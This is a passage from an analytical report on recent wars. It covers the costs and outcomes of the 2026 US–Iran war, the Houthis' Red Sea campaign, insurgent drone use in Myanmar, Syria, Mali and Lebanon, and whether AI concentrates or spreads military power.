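The officials' numbers fit the CSIS count. If the United States began with 452 THAAD interceptors and fired 200, it used 44 percent, so CNN's figure for THAAD looks too high. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates costs for Congress, thinks the military has probably used between half and two-thirds of its stock of certain interceptors, and that replacing some of them would take at least five years. CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* estimates that replacing the Patriot, THAAD and Tomahawk missiles would take three years or more. Until the missiles are replaced, the United States would have fewer of them for a war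 with China. The Pentagon's acquisition office has acknowledged "strategic inventory shortfalls", although Trump says the country has more munitions than it could ever use.

The money matters less. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that military operations had cost $38 billion by 1 August, about 4 percent of a year's American military spending. CSIS's estimate had already reached around $40 billion in June because it included damage to bases. American households have probably paid at least as much. A Brown University project estimated that they had spent an extra $40 billion on fuel by early summer, and Moody's put the total cost to Americans at $132 billion.

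The Congressional Research Service observes that, with few American casualties, the public has focused on the resources the war consumes. In July the House opened the way for up to $60 billion in extra defence money, but by early October the Senate had not taken up the measure. This delay is some of the political friction Mack described, but it has not forced Trump to settle.

### What Iran has lost

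Iran's losses are much heavier. By 7 April the attacks had killed 3,636 people, 1,701 of them civilians, including the children at the school in Minab. As many as 3.2 million Iranians had to leave their homes. Inflation reached 84 percent in August, and the currency fell to a record low in September. One analyst argues that the government is deliberately shifting the economic burden onto households and firms by suppressing demand for imports.

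Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him but has not appeared in public, and he reportedly sends handwritten orders by courier. Militants in Pakistan took similar precautions against drones. A state can apparently keep running this way for months, though this must slow its negotiations and its response to a crisis.

The weapons that survived were mostly small, mobile or underground. American strikes destroyed most of the conventional navy, but the Revolutionary Guard, a force separate from the regular military, still has small boats and minelayers. In May unnamed officials told reporters that Iran retained as much as 75 percent of its mobile launchers and 70 percent of its missiles. If so, much of the fall in launches in March came from crews hiding or saving missiles. Even a system that can process thousands of targets a day cannot hit a launcher it has not found. Iran has since restarted missile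 production underground, and according to one September analysis, it was likely to rebuild its drone force within months.

Iran has lost no territory, because the United States and Israel sent no army to take any.

### Has either side achieved its aims?

The War Zone's *Questions Loom Over Iran Ceasefire* (2026) reported that both sides claimed victory when the first ceasefire began. Judged by their stated aims, neither did as well as it claimed.

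| Aim | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States: destroy Iran's missiles | Much of the stock survived, and production has restarted |
| United States: eliminate its navy | Largely achieved for big ships, not for small boats |
| United States: prevent a nuclear weapon | Iran has no known weapon, but inspectors have had no access to the bombed sites |
| United States: end support for armed groups | Hezbollah, the Houthis and Iraqi militias all fought in 2026 |
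| United States, at times: a new government | The Islamic Republic is still in power |
| Iran: survive | Achieved |
| Iran: end the war and prevent new attacks | Not achieved |
| Iran: end sanctions | About two weeks of relief on oil sales, then harsher sanctions |
| Iran: control the strait | It can frighten off most ships, but the US Navy blockades its own ports |

Judged this way, Iran has done better, mainly because it set itself an easier task. *What Has the Iran war achieved?* (Ruthven, 2026) reached a similar view in May, pointing to a hardline government still in power, depleted American missile stocks and Iran's continued leverage over the strait. The Express Tribune's *As Trump claims victory, Iran emerges bruised but powerful* quotes the Saudi analyst Ali Shihabi as saying that leaving the strait effectively in Iranian hands would be a defeat for Trump.

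Others think a long conflict favours the United States. A former American official cited by the Congressional Research Service calls the present level of fighting "relatively affordable" and expects Iran's position to weaken faster than America's. About 20 American warships maintain the blockade, and by September they had turned away hundreds of merchant ships. Pezeshkian said in August that Iran could not fight forever and should make peace while it was in a position of power. The disagreement is about whether poverty in Iran will push its government to make concessions before oil prices push the American government to do so. Iran's record supports those who doubt that sanctions will work. Its economy shrank by a fifth between 2011 and 2015, and it then accepted limits on its nuclear programme but kept its missiles and its allies.

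### The Houthis in the Red Sea

The Houthis began attacking merchant ships in November 2023, saying they were supporting the Palestinians in Gaza. By January 2025 they had attacked more than 100 ships, hit a few dozen, sunk two and killed four sailors. In response, most large shipping companies sent their vessels around southern Africa. The number of ships using the Suez Canal fell from more than 26,000 in 2023 to about 13,000 in 2024, and Egypt lost roughly $7 billion in revenue.

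American and British air strikes from January 2024 did not stop the attacks. On 15 March 2025 Trump ordered a much heavier campaign, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in just over seven weeks. The *New York Times* reported that the first month alone cost about $1 billion. The Houthis shot down seven Reapers. Two F/A-18 fighters also fell overboard from the carrier *Harry S. Truman*, one as the ship turned sharply, reportedly to avoid Houthi fire. The bombing killed civilians, including at least 68 African migrants in a detention centre in Saada, by the Houthis' count.

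Oman mediated a deal that ended the campaign on 6 May. The United States would stop bombing and the Houthis would stop attacking American ships. The United States had wanted to restore free passage for everyone, but the deal protected only its own ships, not Israel or ships that the Houthis linked to it. Trump said the Houthis had capitulated, and the Houthis said the Americans had backed down. In July the Houthis sank two more merchant ships, and they paused their attacks only after the Gaza ceasefire that October.

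In July 2026 the Houthis resumed attacks on Saudi Arabia and on ships linked to it, after air strikes attributed to the Saudis diverted a flight from Iran. The Saudis were vulnerable because they were sending oil by pipeline to the Red Sea to avoid Hormuz. In September the Houthis seized the coast beside the Bab el-Mandeb, the strait at the sea's southern end, and closed it to Saudi-linked ships. They reportedly assured American officials, again in Oman, that they would leave American vessels alone.

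The fighting continued in November. The Maritime Executive's *Houthis Recapture Positions Overlooking the Bab el Mandeb* (2026) reported no major advances by mid-month. But about a week later, The Jerusalem Post's *Houthi advance toward Aden threatens Saudi Arabia, global shipping* reported that government forces had withdrawn from strategic positions on the coast. On 30 November, according to The DeepDraft's *Houthis Order Ships Out of Saudi Red Sea Ports* (2026), the Houthis claimed a strike on Jeddah, which Saudi Arabia had not confirmed.

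A Yemeni ministry counted 1,100 merchant ships passing through the Bab el-Mandeb in November, according to Al-Manar's *عبور ألف و100 سفينة تجارية دولية مضيق باب المندب* (2026). Al-Manar belongs to Hezbollah and the ministry is presumably the Houthis' own, so both have reason to make the strait look open. Even this count is only about 37 ships a day, roughly half the traffic before the attacks began.

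### Winning with nobody to expel

In the cases Mack studied, the stronger side eventually withdrew its army, and that decision was hard to reverse. The United States had no occupying army to withdraw from Iran or Yemen. It can stop bombing one week and start again the next, as it did with Iran in July and September. A weaker side in this position can keep its enemy from winning without becoming any safer. This fits Gartzke's prediction that automated wars will be more frequent and less decisive, although crewed aircraft and missiles did most of the damage in both campaigns.

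Mack's idea about interests explains the different endings fairly well. In a leaked discussion before the 2025 strikes, Vice President JD Vance pointed out that only 3 percent of American trade used the Suez Canal, compared with 40 percent of Europe's. The United States could abandon that fight with little loss by making a deal for its own ships. Preventing an Iranian nuclear weapon matters much more to the United States, and a separate deal for American ships would not solve the problem in Hormuz because disruption there affects prices everywhere.

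Gartzke also expected a side that cannot reach enemy soldiers to attack allies and supplies, and both Iran and the Houthis did. Saudi Arabia's refusal to support the operation in May suggests the method works. But it also makes enemies. Saudi Arabia joined American strikes on Iraqi militias in July and signed a defence pact with Turkey and Pakistan in August.

Arreguín-Toft's theory fits Iran less well. By his formula the United States, with about 340 million people and 1.3 million troops, is only four times as powerful as Iran, with 92 million and 610,000. That is below his threshold for an asymmetric war, even though the American military budget is 129 times larger. The two sides' strategies are also hard to classify. The United States began by attacking Iran's forces directly, and Iran responded by raising the price of oil to weaken American will. Those are opposite approaches, which should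 favour Iran. Since April, however, both sides have been trying to exhaust each other's economies. If that counts as the same approach, the advantage passes to the United States, as the former American official believes.

Lyall and Wilson's argument hardly applies here, because nobody had to separate insurgents from villagers. Surveillance was therefore easier than in Gaza, but it still missed most of the launchers.

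### Would cheaper interceptors or ground troops have helped?

Cheaper interceptors would have saved some of the missing missiles, but probably fewer than one would expect from the number of drones. American forces fired about 2,050 Patriot, THAAD and ship-launched Standard interceptors. If they stopped half of the 1,500 ballistic missiles in Cooper's count, as CSIS's assumptions imply, and used one or two interceptors on each, then they fired between 750 and 1,500 at ballistic missiles, which small interceptor drones cannot stop. That leaves 550 to 1,300 that a cheaper weapon might have replaced, though the range is rough because the counts cover slightly different periods. The saving would matter a great deal in a war with China, but it would not have reopened the strait, because shipowners stay away when a few vessels in a hundred are at risk, and interceptors do not stop mines or fast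 boats.

Ground troops could deal with boats and mines by seizing the coast. The Congressional Research Service also mentions Kharg Island, which has handled 90 percent of Iran's oil exports, and the stockpile of enriched uranium as possible objectives. Occupying the whole country would be infeasible, because at the usual 20 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants it would take about 1.8 million, more than the entire active American military. Occupying the province beside the strait, which has roughly two million people, would take about 40,000, which is feasible. But Iran could keep hitting ships with Shaheds from far inland, and it could hit American soldiers on the coast much more easily than a carrier. Iran would then be fighting to expel an occupier, and Mack's theory would apply in full.

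In Yemen, local forces could have provided the ground troops. In 2018, government forces backed by Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates came close to taking Hodeidah, the Houthis' main port. They stopped under international pressure because most of the country's food came through the port. The United States sent no troops to help them try again in 2025, and a year later the Houthis took more of the coast.

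## Have drones helped insurgents win?

Drones have helped insurgents capture bases and towns, but they have seldom decided a war. The clearest rebel victory of recent years, in Syria in 2024, came against an army that was already falling apart. Most insurgents don't have the Houthis' missiles or a strait to close, but they can buy a quadcopter, a small four-rotor aircraft made for photography or farming, and modify it to drop a grenade or crash into a vehicle.

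### How many groups attack with drones

ACLED's *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) counts 469 non-state armed groups that had attacked with drones at least once in the five years to late 2025, 58 of them for the first time that year. The total includes gangs and drug cartels as well as insurgents. The Institute for Economics and Peace's *Global Peace Index 2026* counts 565 groups between 2018 and 2025. It also reports that drone attacks rose to about 116 times their earlier number. That rise probably includes attacks by states at war, such as Russia and Ukraine, so it is a poor measure of insurgents' drone use.

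Most insurgent drone attacks kill few people. *Still Aiming at the Harder Targets* (Haugstvedt, 2024) covers 1,122 reported attacks between 2006 and 2023. About half reached their targets, and defenders stopped 37 percent. The 623 attacks with a known death toll killed 494 people, an average of 0.79 per attack. Two attacks on military sites in Yemen and Syria, which also involved missiles, account for 200 of those deaths. Without them the average falls to 0.47, so a typical attack probably killed nobody. The average is higher in GTTAC, a terrorism database compiled for the US State Department, which records about 1,300 deaths in 810 attacks, or 1.6 per attack. GTTAC includes only attacks that meet the American legal definition of terrorism, and many of them came after October 2023.

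Researchers build these datasets mainly from news reports and social media, so the datasets best cover the wars that journalists follow. Haugstvedt found only 27 drone attacks in Myanmar by the end of 2023, yet in November 2023 the junta's spokesman had complained of hundreds of bombs dropped from drones. Bata and Figueiredo's *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (2026) now ranks Myanmar's rate of such attacks among the highest in the world. For Colombia in 2025, ACLED counted 149 attacks and the defence ministry 333, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026). Sometimes it is unclear whether drones were used at all. When Islamic State fighters attacked the airport in Niger's capital in January 2026, some reports mentioned drones and others only mortars and rocket-propelled grenades, according to Serwat's *Reported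 drone use in the Niamey airport attack* (2026).

The biggest gap in attack counts is reconnaissance. A drone that finds an unguarded approach or corrects mortar fire may help insurgents more than one that drops a grenade, but it is rarely counted. Dass (2025), in *African Non-State Actors Put Drones on the Attack*, describes how African groups used drones to gather intelligence before they started arming them. Counting groups can mislead too, because a gang that attacked once counts the same as the Houthis, who carried out 431 of the attacks in Haugstvedt's data.

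### Myanmar: an early lead for the rebels

Myanmar's army overthrew the elected government in February 2021 and shot protesters. Its opponents formed militias called People's Defence Forces, many of which allied with ethnic armies that had fought the state for decades. The new militias had few guns and no aircraft, so volunteers converted camera quadcopters and larger crop-spraying drones to carry small bombs. Bata and Figueiredo attribute the speed of this change to commercial parts, freely available instructions and informal networks in which groups taught one another. The army had jets and helicopters but few small drones, so for two years or more the rebels had the advantage at low altitude.

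Myanmar's insurgents used drones to greatest effect in Operation 1027, which began on 27 October 2023. Three ethnic armies attacked military posts across northern Shan State, near the Chinese border. Many posts stood on isolated hilltops, with trenches that protected soldiers from an assault up the slope but not from bombs dropped by drones. The drones hit the trenches and heavy-weapon crews before the infantry attacked. The junta's spokesman admitted that troops had abandoned some positions.

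In January 2024 nearly 2,400 Myanmar soldiers surrendered in the border town of Laukkai. The army lost a regional command headquarters for the first time in early August, when Lashio fell, and in December the Arakan Army captured a second one at Ann, in the west. A BBC study at the end of 2024 estimated that the military fully controlled only 21 percent of Myanmar, while ethnic armies and resistance groups held 42 percent.

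Drones were only part of the reason Operation 1027 succeeded in Myanmar. The three armies behind it had thousands of trained fighters, as well as artillery and rockets. They also surprised the junta's army, which was short of recruits and scattered across hundreds of small posts. China apparently let the offensive go ahead because it was angry about fraud gangs that operated on its border under the protection of the junta's allies.

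### How the junta caught up

Myanmar's junta bought drones, jammed the radio links to the rebels' drones and began conscripting young people in 2024. Jamming works well against commercial drones because most of them use a few standard frequencies. Horsey, Ellis and colleagues (2025) concluded in *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* that Chinese and Russian help had let the army reduce but not eliminate the rebels' advantage.

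The army also turned to an even simpler aircraft, the paramotor, which is a paraglider whose pilot wears an engine and propeller. Sterman (2026), in *Under the New Logic of Drone Warfare*, cites figures from the rebels' National Unity Government for attacks since the start of 2025:

| Type of attack | Number | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional air strikes | more than 7,500 | about 71% |
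| Paramotors and other light piloted aircraft | more than 1,600 | about 15% |
| Drones | 1,459 | about 14% |

These figures come from one side in the war, which has an interest in publicising the bombing. But if the proportions are roughly right, the junta's drones matter much less than its jets. Its use of paramotors, which carry pilots, is also hard to reconcile with Gartzke's account of automation, in which governments use machines to keep their own people out of danger. Sterman argues that in wars where many people are already dying, armies want drones because they are a cheap way to add firepower, and a cheap piloted aircraft serves the same purpose. Paramotors work best over flat country, such as the central plains. In October 2025 one bombed a festival gathering in Sagaing Region and killed at least 20 people.

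Small drones have also given Myanmar's army a way to attack rebels near the Thai border. Karen News' *Myanmar Junta Deploys FPV Suicide Drones South of Myawaddy Following Frontline Losses* (2026) reports that stray artillery rounds landed in Thailand this autumn and drew sharp warnings from the Thai government. The army stopped shelling the area and, from 7 November, attacked with FPV drones instead. A border protects guerrillas partly because the army fighting them is afraid of hitting the neighbouring country, and a pilot who can see the target through a camera has less reason to hold back.

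China did at least as much as drones to reverse the rebels' gains. After an ethnic army captured Lashio, China closed border crossings and cut off the group's supplies, and the group handed the city back to the military in April 2025. The military then retook several towns on the main road to China. In a deal that China mediated, another ethnic army agreed to give up the ruby-mining town of Mogok, but fighting continues nearby, according to DVB's *Military sends convoy to Mogok as clashes persist one year after handover* (2026).

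### Who holds Myanmar in late 2026?

The rebels' drone advantage was temporary, but they have kept more territory than one might expect. They still hold more than a third of Myanmar, according to YAC News' *Five years after the coup, Myanmar's resistance holds more than a third* (2026). This is a weak source for such an estimate, and its method probably differs from the BBC's, so the apparent fall from 42 percent is only a rough guide. Reports from the front also suggest that the army is advancing slowly and not everywhere. State media said in November that troops had captured a resistance headquarters and ten other bases in the south (ABC News, *Myanmar army seizes key resistance HQ and bases held by opposition*, 2026). In October, hundreds of soldiers were advancing on resistance-held oilfields in the centre of the country (DVB, *Hundreds of troops advance across Magway Region*, 2026).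 But in late November, Kachin forces took an outpost in northern Shan State and cut a military supply route from Mandalay (DVB, *KIA seizes regime outpost in northern Shan State*, 2026).

Drones still help Myanmar's rebels most against garrisons that the army cannot supply by road. Transport helicopters have to land near these posts, at sites that are easy to predict. In *Myanmar’s resistance is hunting junta helicopters at the landing zone*, the Midgard OSINT Review (2026) finds that rebels have attacked helicopters at such sites in three regions since 2024, though it has little confidence in individual claims of damage. If the attacks succeed, it expects the army to abandon outposts rather than reduce airstrikes, because the jets that bomb the rebels use distant airfields.

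Russia copied Ukraine's FPV drones within a year, while Myanmar's junta took perhaps two or three to match the rebels. The junta was poorer and under sanctions, and it seems to have taken the threat seriously only after Operation 1027. That delay gave the rebels time to capture towns, which are harder to defend than to take. Guerrillas can leave a village when aircraft appear, but a movement that governs a town has offices, hospitals and markets that its enemy can bomb. Drones helped the rebels move from guerrilla warfare to a direct strategy, against which a stronger army should do better under Arreguín-Toft's theory.

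### Syria: a breakthrough, then a collapse

The Syrian government and its allies, Russia and Iran, used drones long before the rebel group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) had many of its own. HTS, which governed the north-western province of Idlib, spent years building a drone unit called the Shaheen ("falcon") brigades. On 27 November 2024 it launched an offensive towards Aleppo. Drones struck vehicles and command posts ahead of small assault teams, and most of the city fell in three days. President Assad fled to Moscow on 8 December.

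The government relied mostly on Russian and Syrian air strikes, which were too few to stop the advance. The Shaheen units probably shortened the battle for Aleppo, but they do not explain why Damascus fell almost without a fight. Many Syrian soldiers were conscripts who earned a few tens of dollars a month, and Assad offered a 50 percent pay rise too late. Israel had just badly damaged Hezbollah, which had supplied some of his best infantry, and Russia was busy in Ukraine. The *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius also reported that Ukrainian intelligence had sent HTS about 20 operators and 150 FPV drones a few weeks earlier, though the Western intelligence officials he cited thought this help made only a modest difference.

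HTS's leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, became president in January 2025. His government inherited an army with almost no air defence, and the drones that had helped the rebels take power could not protect the country from a modern air force. In the days after Assad fell, Israel bombed hundreds of military sites in Syria without serious opposition.

### The Sahel: drones on both sides

Mali's government also had drones first. It received Turkish Bayraktar TB2s in 2022, and they helped its army and the Russian mercenary group Wagner retake the northern town of Kidal from Tuareg separatists in November 2023. The separatists, who now call themselves the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), were already preparing to respond. Ukrainians had trained FLA members on a 30-day course outside Mali that year, according to an FLA spokesman quoted in *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones*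 (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026). The group first used one-way attack drones in July 2024 at Tinzaouaten, near the Algerian border, in a battle that killed dozens of Russians.

JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate and the region's strongest jihadist group, had less success at first. In September 2023 one of its quadcopters dropped two bombs on a rival militia, and neither exploded. ACLED data given to Corey-Boulet and colleagues show 187 JNIM drone attacks from then until mid-November 2026, or 235 across four countries when the FLA's are included. ADF Magazine, which US Africa Command publishes, counted nearly 60 insurgent drone attacks across Africa in 2025, about triple the number in 2024. If both counts are right, well over half of the 235 attacks came in 2026, but the magazine's analysts may have used a narrower definition.

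In April 2026 JNIM and the FLA launched simultaneous attacks across Mali, taking Kidal and several other towns and killing the defence minister at his home. On 28 September JNIM ambushed a convoy near Niono, in the centre of the country, and killed at least four Russians. It attacked with drones before its fighters moved in, according to *AES : comment les djihadistes ont appris à frapper avec des drones* (Noude, 2026).

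Africa Corps, the Russian defence ministry force that replaced Wagner, has about 2,500 men in Mali and answered with more strikes. Military Africa's *Africa Corps runs Mali’s long-range drone war with Russian systems* (2026) describes it using Geran drones and Lancets, small one-way attack drones that work with a separate surveillance drone. Lewis (2026), in *Russia’s Africa Corps deploys new drone in Mali as strikes increase*, reports an analysis by Conflict Insights Group, an American research organisation:

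| Air and drone strikes in Mali | 52 weeks before April 2026 | After April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes a week | just under 7 | nearly 16 |
| Deaths a week | just under 25 | more than 60 |
| Deaths per strike | about 3.6 | about 3.8 |

Each strike was about as deadly as before, so the death toll rose because there were more strikes. Russian and Malian forces have retaken some of the lost territory, but the researchers expect the civilian deaths to bring the insurgents recruits, as Arreguín-Toft would. Goxho (2026) describes remote warfare as a Western method for avoiding casualties that cheap drones have now made available to almost anyone. Mali's junta and its Russian partners have adopted the method and its main weakness, that drones can kill people in places where the government has no one to stay and govern.

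The government side more than doubled its air strikes after April, so Corey-Boulet and colleagues go too far when they write that insurgents have taken away the air superiority governments once had. But the insurgents have made aircraft unsafe on the ground and convoys unsafe on the road, which is a serious problem for armies that depend on both. In *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars*, Allen (2026) thinks easier access to drones has given armed groups the advantage and recommends that African governments build several layers of defence.

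JNIM has also achieved a great deal without drones. From September 2025 its fighters attacked fuel tankers on the roads into Mali, causing shortages in the capital, Bamako, that closed schools for two weeks. In Burkina Faso, whose army also flies Turkish drones, hundreds of JNIM fighters overran a base in the town of Djibo in May 2025 and killed about 100 soldiers.

### Hezbollah after 2024

Israel flew drones over Lebanon decades before Hezbollah had any. In 2006 Hezbollah became the first armed group known to have launched armed drones. It sent three towards Israel, and Israeli fighter jets shot them all down. By 2024 it was having more success, and that October one of its drones hit an Israeli army training base near Binyamina and killed four soldiers.

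Hezbollah still lost its war with Israel badly. Israel blew up thousands of the group's pagers and radios, killed its leader, Hassan Nasrallah, and invaded southern Lebanon. One estimate put Hezbollah's dead at up to 4,000. Assad's fall then cut the land route Iran had used to supply it.

When the fighting resumed in 2026, Hezbollah attacked Israeli soldiers in southern Lebanon with cheap FPV drones controlled through fibre-optic cable, which Israel's jammers could not stop. An October article in the American magazine *Reason* says these drones caught the army off guard and dates them to April 2024, but 2026 is much more likely, because even Russia had only begun to use such drones in early 2024. A *Times of Israel* headline presented them as a threat to Israel's whole strategy in Lebanon, which depended on holding ground near the border.

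Hezbollah has returned to the kind of guerrilla war it fought against Israel's occupation until 2000, using drones in place of some roadside bombs. But the cable limits these drones' range, and they cannot stop air strikes. Hezbollah shot down several large Israeli drones in 2024, but it has never been able to keep Israel's jets away. It can make an occupation harder to sustain, but it has not recovered what it lost in 2024.

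### How much did drones contribute?

Each group had other advantages, and each enemy had other problems.

| War | Outside help for the insurgents | The insurgents' own strengths | The army they faced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | China tolerated the 2023 offensive, then opposed further gains | Experienced ethnic armies, border trade, wide popular support | Short of recruits and spread across isolated posts |
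| Syria | Turkish protection for Idlib, some Ukrainian help | A single command and years of governing a province | Badly paid conscripts whose allies had left |
| Mali | Ukrainian trainers for the FLA | Taxes, gold and rural courts; Tuareg support in the north | Weakened by coups, reliant on about 2,500 Russians |
| Lebanon | Iranian money and weapons | Prepared positions and support among Shia communities | One of the world's best equipped |

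The condition of the opposing army explains the results better than the quality of the insurgents' drones does. Hezbollah almost certainly had more and better drones than HTS did in 2024, but it faced the strongest army and has gained the least. The Syrian rebels, led by HTS, faced the weakest army and overthrew the government.

Foreign sponsors can make drones more effective, but seldom replace fighters. CNN reported in September that about fifteen Ukrainian specialists were working with the FLA in Mali this year. Sergey Eledinov argues in allAfrica's *Who Wins From Ukraine's Drones in Mali?* (2026) that so few people could not have changed the character of the fighting, and that the FLA and JNIM took Kidal themselves. He also thinks the help has harmed Ukraine, because Mali's government can now blame its defeats on foreigners. In Sudan, sponsors provide weapons on a much larger scale. The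 army gets drones from Turkey, Russia, Iran and Egypt, and its enemy, the Rapid Support Forces, gets them through networks linked to the United Arab Emirates. Neither side has won, though drones killed at least 2,670 people in Sudan in 2025, seven times as many as the year before, according to The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026).

Drones were still more than a minor factor. Insurgents in Myanmar had fought for decades without capturing a regional military headquarters, then captured two in 2024. Surprise, numbers and low morale in the army may have mattered more, but drones let lightly armed fighters attack fortified posts without the aircraft that armies normally send first.

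### Ethiopia, where the government had the drones

In late 2021, government drones helped stop a rebel army that was advancing on Ethiopia's capital, Addis Ababa. The Tigray People's Liberation Front had been fighting the government since November 2020. It retook its regional capital, Mekelle, in June 2021, then marched south, and by November its troops were about 200 kilometres from Addis Ababa. Several foreign governments told their citizens to leave Ethiopia. The Ethiopian government had obtained armed drones from Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, Iran and China, and used them against columns and supply trucks on the roads behind the Tigrayan front. By 20 December the Tigrayans had announced a withdrawal to their own region.

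The drones worked because the Tigrayans were fighting like a regular army. They had moved hundreds of kilometres along a few mountain roads, with long supply lines and few anti-aircraft weapons left. Kurtz, Lacher and Tull, who studied drones in African wars for the German institute SWP, describe similar conditions in Sudan, where they say the effect of drones depends on access to drones and countermeasures, regular warfare, and a mixture of open and covered terrain. Ethiopia's success had other causes too. Tens of thousands of volunteers joined the army after the prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, announced that he was going to the front, and the neighbouring region's militias and Eritrea fought on the government's side.

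Drones did not end the war, either. A strike on a camp for displaced people at Dedebit in January 2022 killed more than 50. The government needed another offensive that autumn, with huge numbers of infantry, before the Tigrayans signed a peace agreement in November. The government has since failed to defeat Fano with drones. Fano is an insurgency in the Amhara region whose fighters move in small groups. By September 2026 war had returned to northern Ethiopia, and in October rebels reportedly used drones in an attack on Addis Ababa.

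Governments elsewhere in Africa have gained less from drones. Modern War Institute's *Drones Aren't the Solution to Africa's Security Crises* concludes that drones have not dramatically shifted the balance for the continent's militaries, and allAfrica's *Africa's Drone Wars Are Growing* finds that they rarely bring victory. Both assessments fit the Ethiopian war as a whole. Drones are most effective against rebels who gather for a decisive attack, the last stage of guerrilla war as Mao and Giap described it, and much less useful against fighters who never gather.

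### What insurgents still lack

Insurgents cannot make nearly as many drones as states can. By Miller's count, the two sides in Ukraine together launch 16,000 to 17,000 small drones a day. JNIM has made 187 drone attacks in three years, and at Ukraine's rate that many drones are launched in about a quarter of an hour. The comparison is a little unfair because one recorded attack can involve several drones, although 79 percent of the attacks in Haugstvedt's data involved only one. Numbers matter when most drones fail. Rebels with a few dozen drones can destroy a post or hit a convoy, but they cannot keep a road closed for months, as Ukrainian and Russian drone crews do.

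Insurgents also lack air defence. Small drones can hit a helicopter as it lands, and a few groups have shoulder-fired missiles, but neither protects a town from jets. A friendly neighbouring country sometimes gives rebels some protection. In April 2025 Algeria shot down a large Malian drone near Tinzaouaten, saying it had crossed the border, which Mali denied. Rebels may be safe from drones across a border only if the neighbour has air defences and is willing to use them.

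Sensor networks are the hardest thing for insurgents to copy. An insurgent with a quadcopter can see what is below it for half an hour, while a state can combine similar footage with satellite images, intercepted calls and video from larger drones that watch all day. Insurgents partly make up for this with informants, who can tell them when a convoy leaves a base. Where the government is unpopular, that may be enough to plan an ambush.

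There is no well-documented case of an insurgent group using a drone that chooses its own targets. BISI's *The Weaponisation of Commercial Drones by Insurgent Groups* describes such groups' drones as remotely piloted, usually without significant autonomy. In the nearest precedent, United Nations experts reported in 2021 that forces allied with Libya's recognised government, rather than insurgents, had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones that could attack without a link to an operator. Groups that Iran supplies, such as Hezbollah and the Houthis, fly long-range drones along programmed routes, which is the simplest kind of automation. Reuters' account of the April fighting in Mali describes a quadcopter that "locks on" to a Russian vehicle, but a skilled pilot steering by hand would look the same on video.

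There are weak signs that armed groups in the Sahel are interested in using AI with drones. The analyst Rida Lyammouri, quoted in Dutch Caribbean News' *Are ‘low-cost, high-impact’ drones making Sahel fighters tougher to beat?*, says that AI tools that work offline can help drones there avoid detection and jamming. The only tool named in the article is an open language model from the French company Mistral, a kind of model that does not steer drones. Lyammouri says armed groups use it for things like training material and press releases.

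Insurgents can afford terminal guidance, since The Fourth Law's module costs about $300, less than many of the drones they fly. They seem to need it less than armies in Ukraine do, because most of the forces they fight have few jammers. The FLA could probably get it from its Ukrainian trainers if it faced more jamming.

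## Does AI concentrate military power or spread it?

In his October 1945 essay *You and the Atom Bomb*, George Orwell argued that rulers tend towards despotism when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles and hand grenades democratic ones. He thought the American and French revolutions were possible because almost any country could make a musket. Only three or four countries could build an atomic bomb, so he expected it to strengthen the few governments that had one.

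Orwell allowed for exceptions to his rule that complex weapons make the strong stronger, and Arreguín-Toft's figures show a large one. Stronger sides won most unequal wars when armies fought with muskets, but only about half of them after 1950, when great powers had bombers and nuclear weapons. Most European colonies also became independent within thirty years of Orwell's prediction that the bomb would leave subject peoples with less hope than ever. His rule could still hold if the cheap assault rifle was the weapon that mattered in those wars, but then nobody can tell which weapon is dominant until afterwards. Orwell also wrote that a simple weapon gives "claws to the weak" only "so long as there is no answer to it", and armies already counter cheap drones with jammers and cheap interceptors.

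### What an army needs to use AI

An army needs several things to use AI, each with its own price, so Orwell's rule has to apply to each one separately.

| What an army needs | Weaker states | Insurgents | Who can withhold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | Can download good ones, some months behind the best | The same, if they have computers to run them | Nobody, after release |
| Computing power | Enough for drones, little for large-scale analysis | Laptops and hobby computers | The United States and the allies that make chips and chip-making machines |
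| Battlefield data | Plenty only after a long war | Little | Allies who share it |
| Sensors and satellites | Their own drones, rented or borrowed satellites | Their own drones | Satellite companies and foreign patrons |
| Drone parts | Mostly from China | Mostly from China | China |
| Factories | Often good enough, with cheap labour | Workshops | Nobody, though an enemy can bomb them |
| Trained people | Thousands within months | A few, often taught by a sponsor | Sponsors |

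Models spread fastest. Anyone can download and run an "open-weight" model, and Scharre cites an October 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the best of these trailed the most advanced models by only three months. Anthropic and OpenAI have delayed releasing their most capable models for fear that attackers would use them to break into computers. But Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated in April 2026 that the best hacking abilities of that time would be openly available within 12 to 18 months. The delay hardly matters for most drones, because a small vision model is enough to follow a truck.

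Computing power spreads much more slowly. Making the most advanced chips requires machines from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, which restrict their sale to China. A guidance module runs on a small computer, but a system that watches thousands of video feeds needs a data centre. Scharre compares computing power to the manufacturing capacity that won industrial wars.

Nobody knows how much military value extra computing power adds. The war on Iran suggests that the gains diminish, at least in bombing, because Maven's operators could reportedly process far more targets a day than American forces struck.

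Weaker states can have better data than superpowers. The driverless-taxi company Waymo has recorded more than 500,000 hours of driving on the roads its cars use, and Steckler points out that armies have nothing comparable for unfamiliar places where they may fight. Ukraine is probably the exception. Reuters reported in December 2024 that a Ukrainian system called OCHI had collected two million hours of drone video since 2022. American forces collect a great deal of data but often can't use it. The manager of one Army AI programme said in 2024 that its data was unlabelled and "spread out all over the place".

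Drone parts are cheap for everyone, as long as China keeps selling them. Chinese drones make up more than 80 percent of the world market, and China dominates the supply of batteries and rare earth minerals. Both Russia and Ukraine depend on Chinese components. One manufacturer told Steckler that building drones in the United States, which bars Chinese components from its weapons, is "literally 100 times more expensive". By halting sales, China could hurt a weaker state's drone force much as SpaceX hurt Russian units when it blocked their Starlink terminals.

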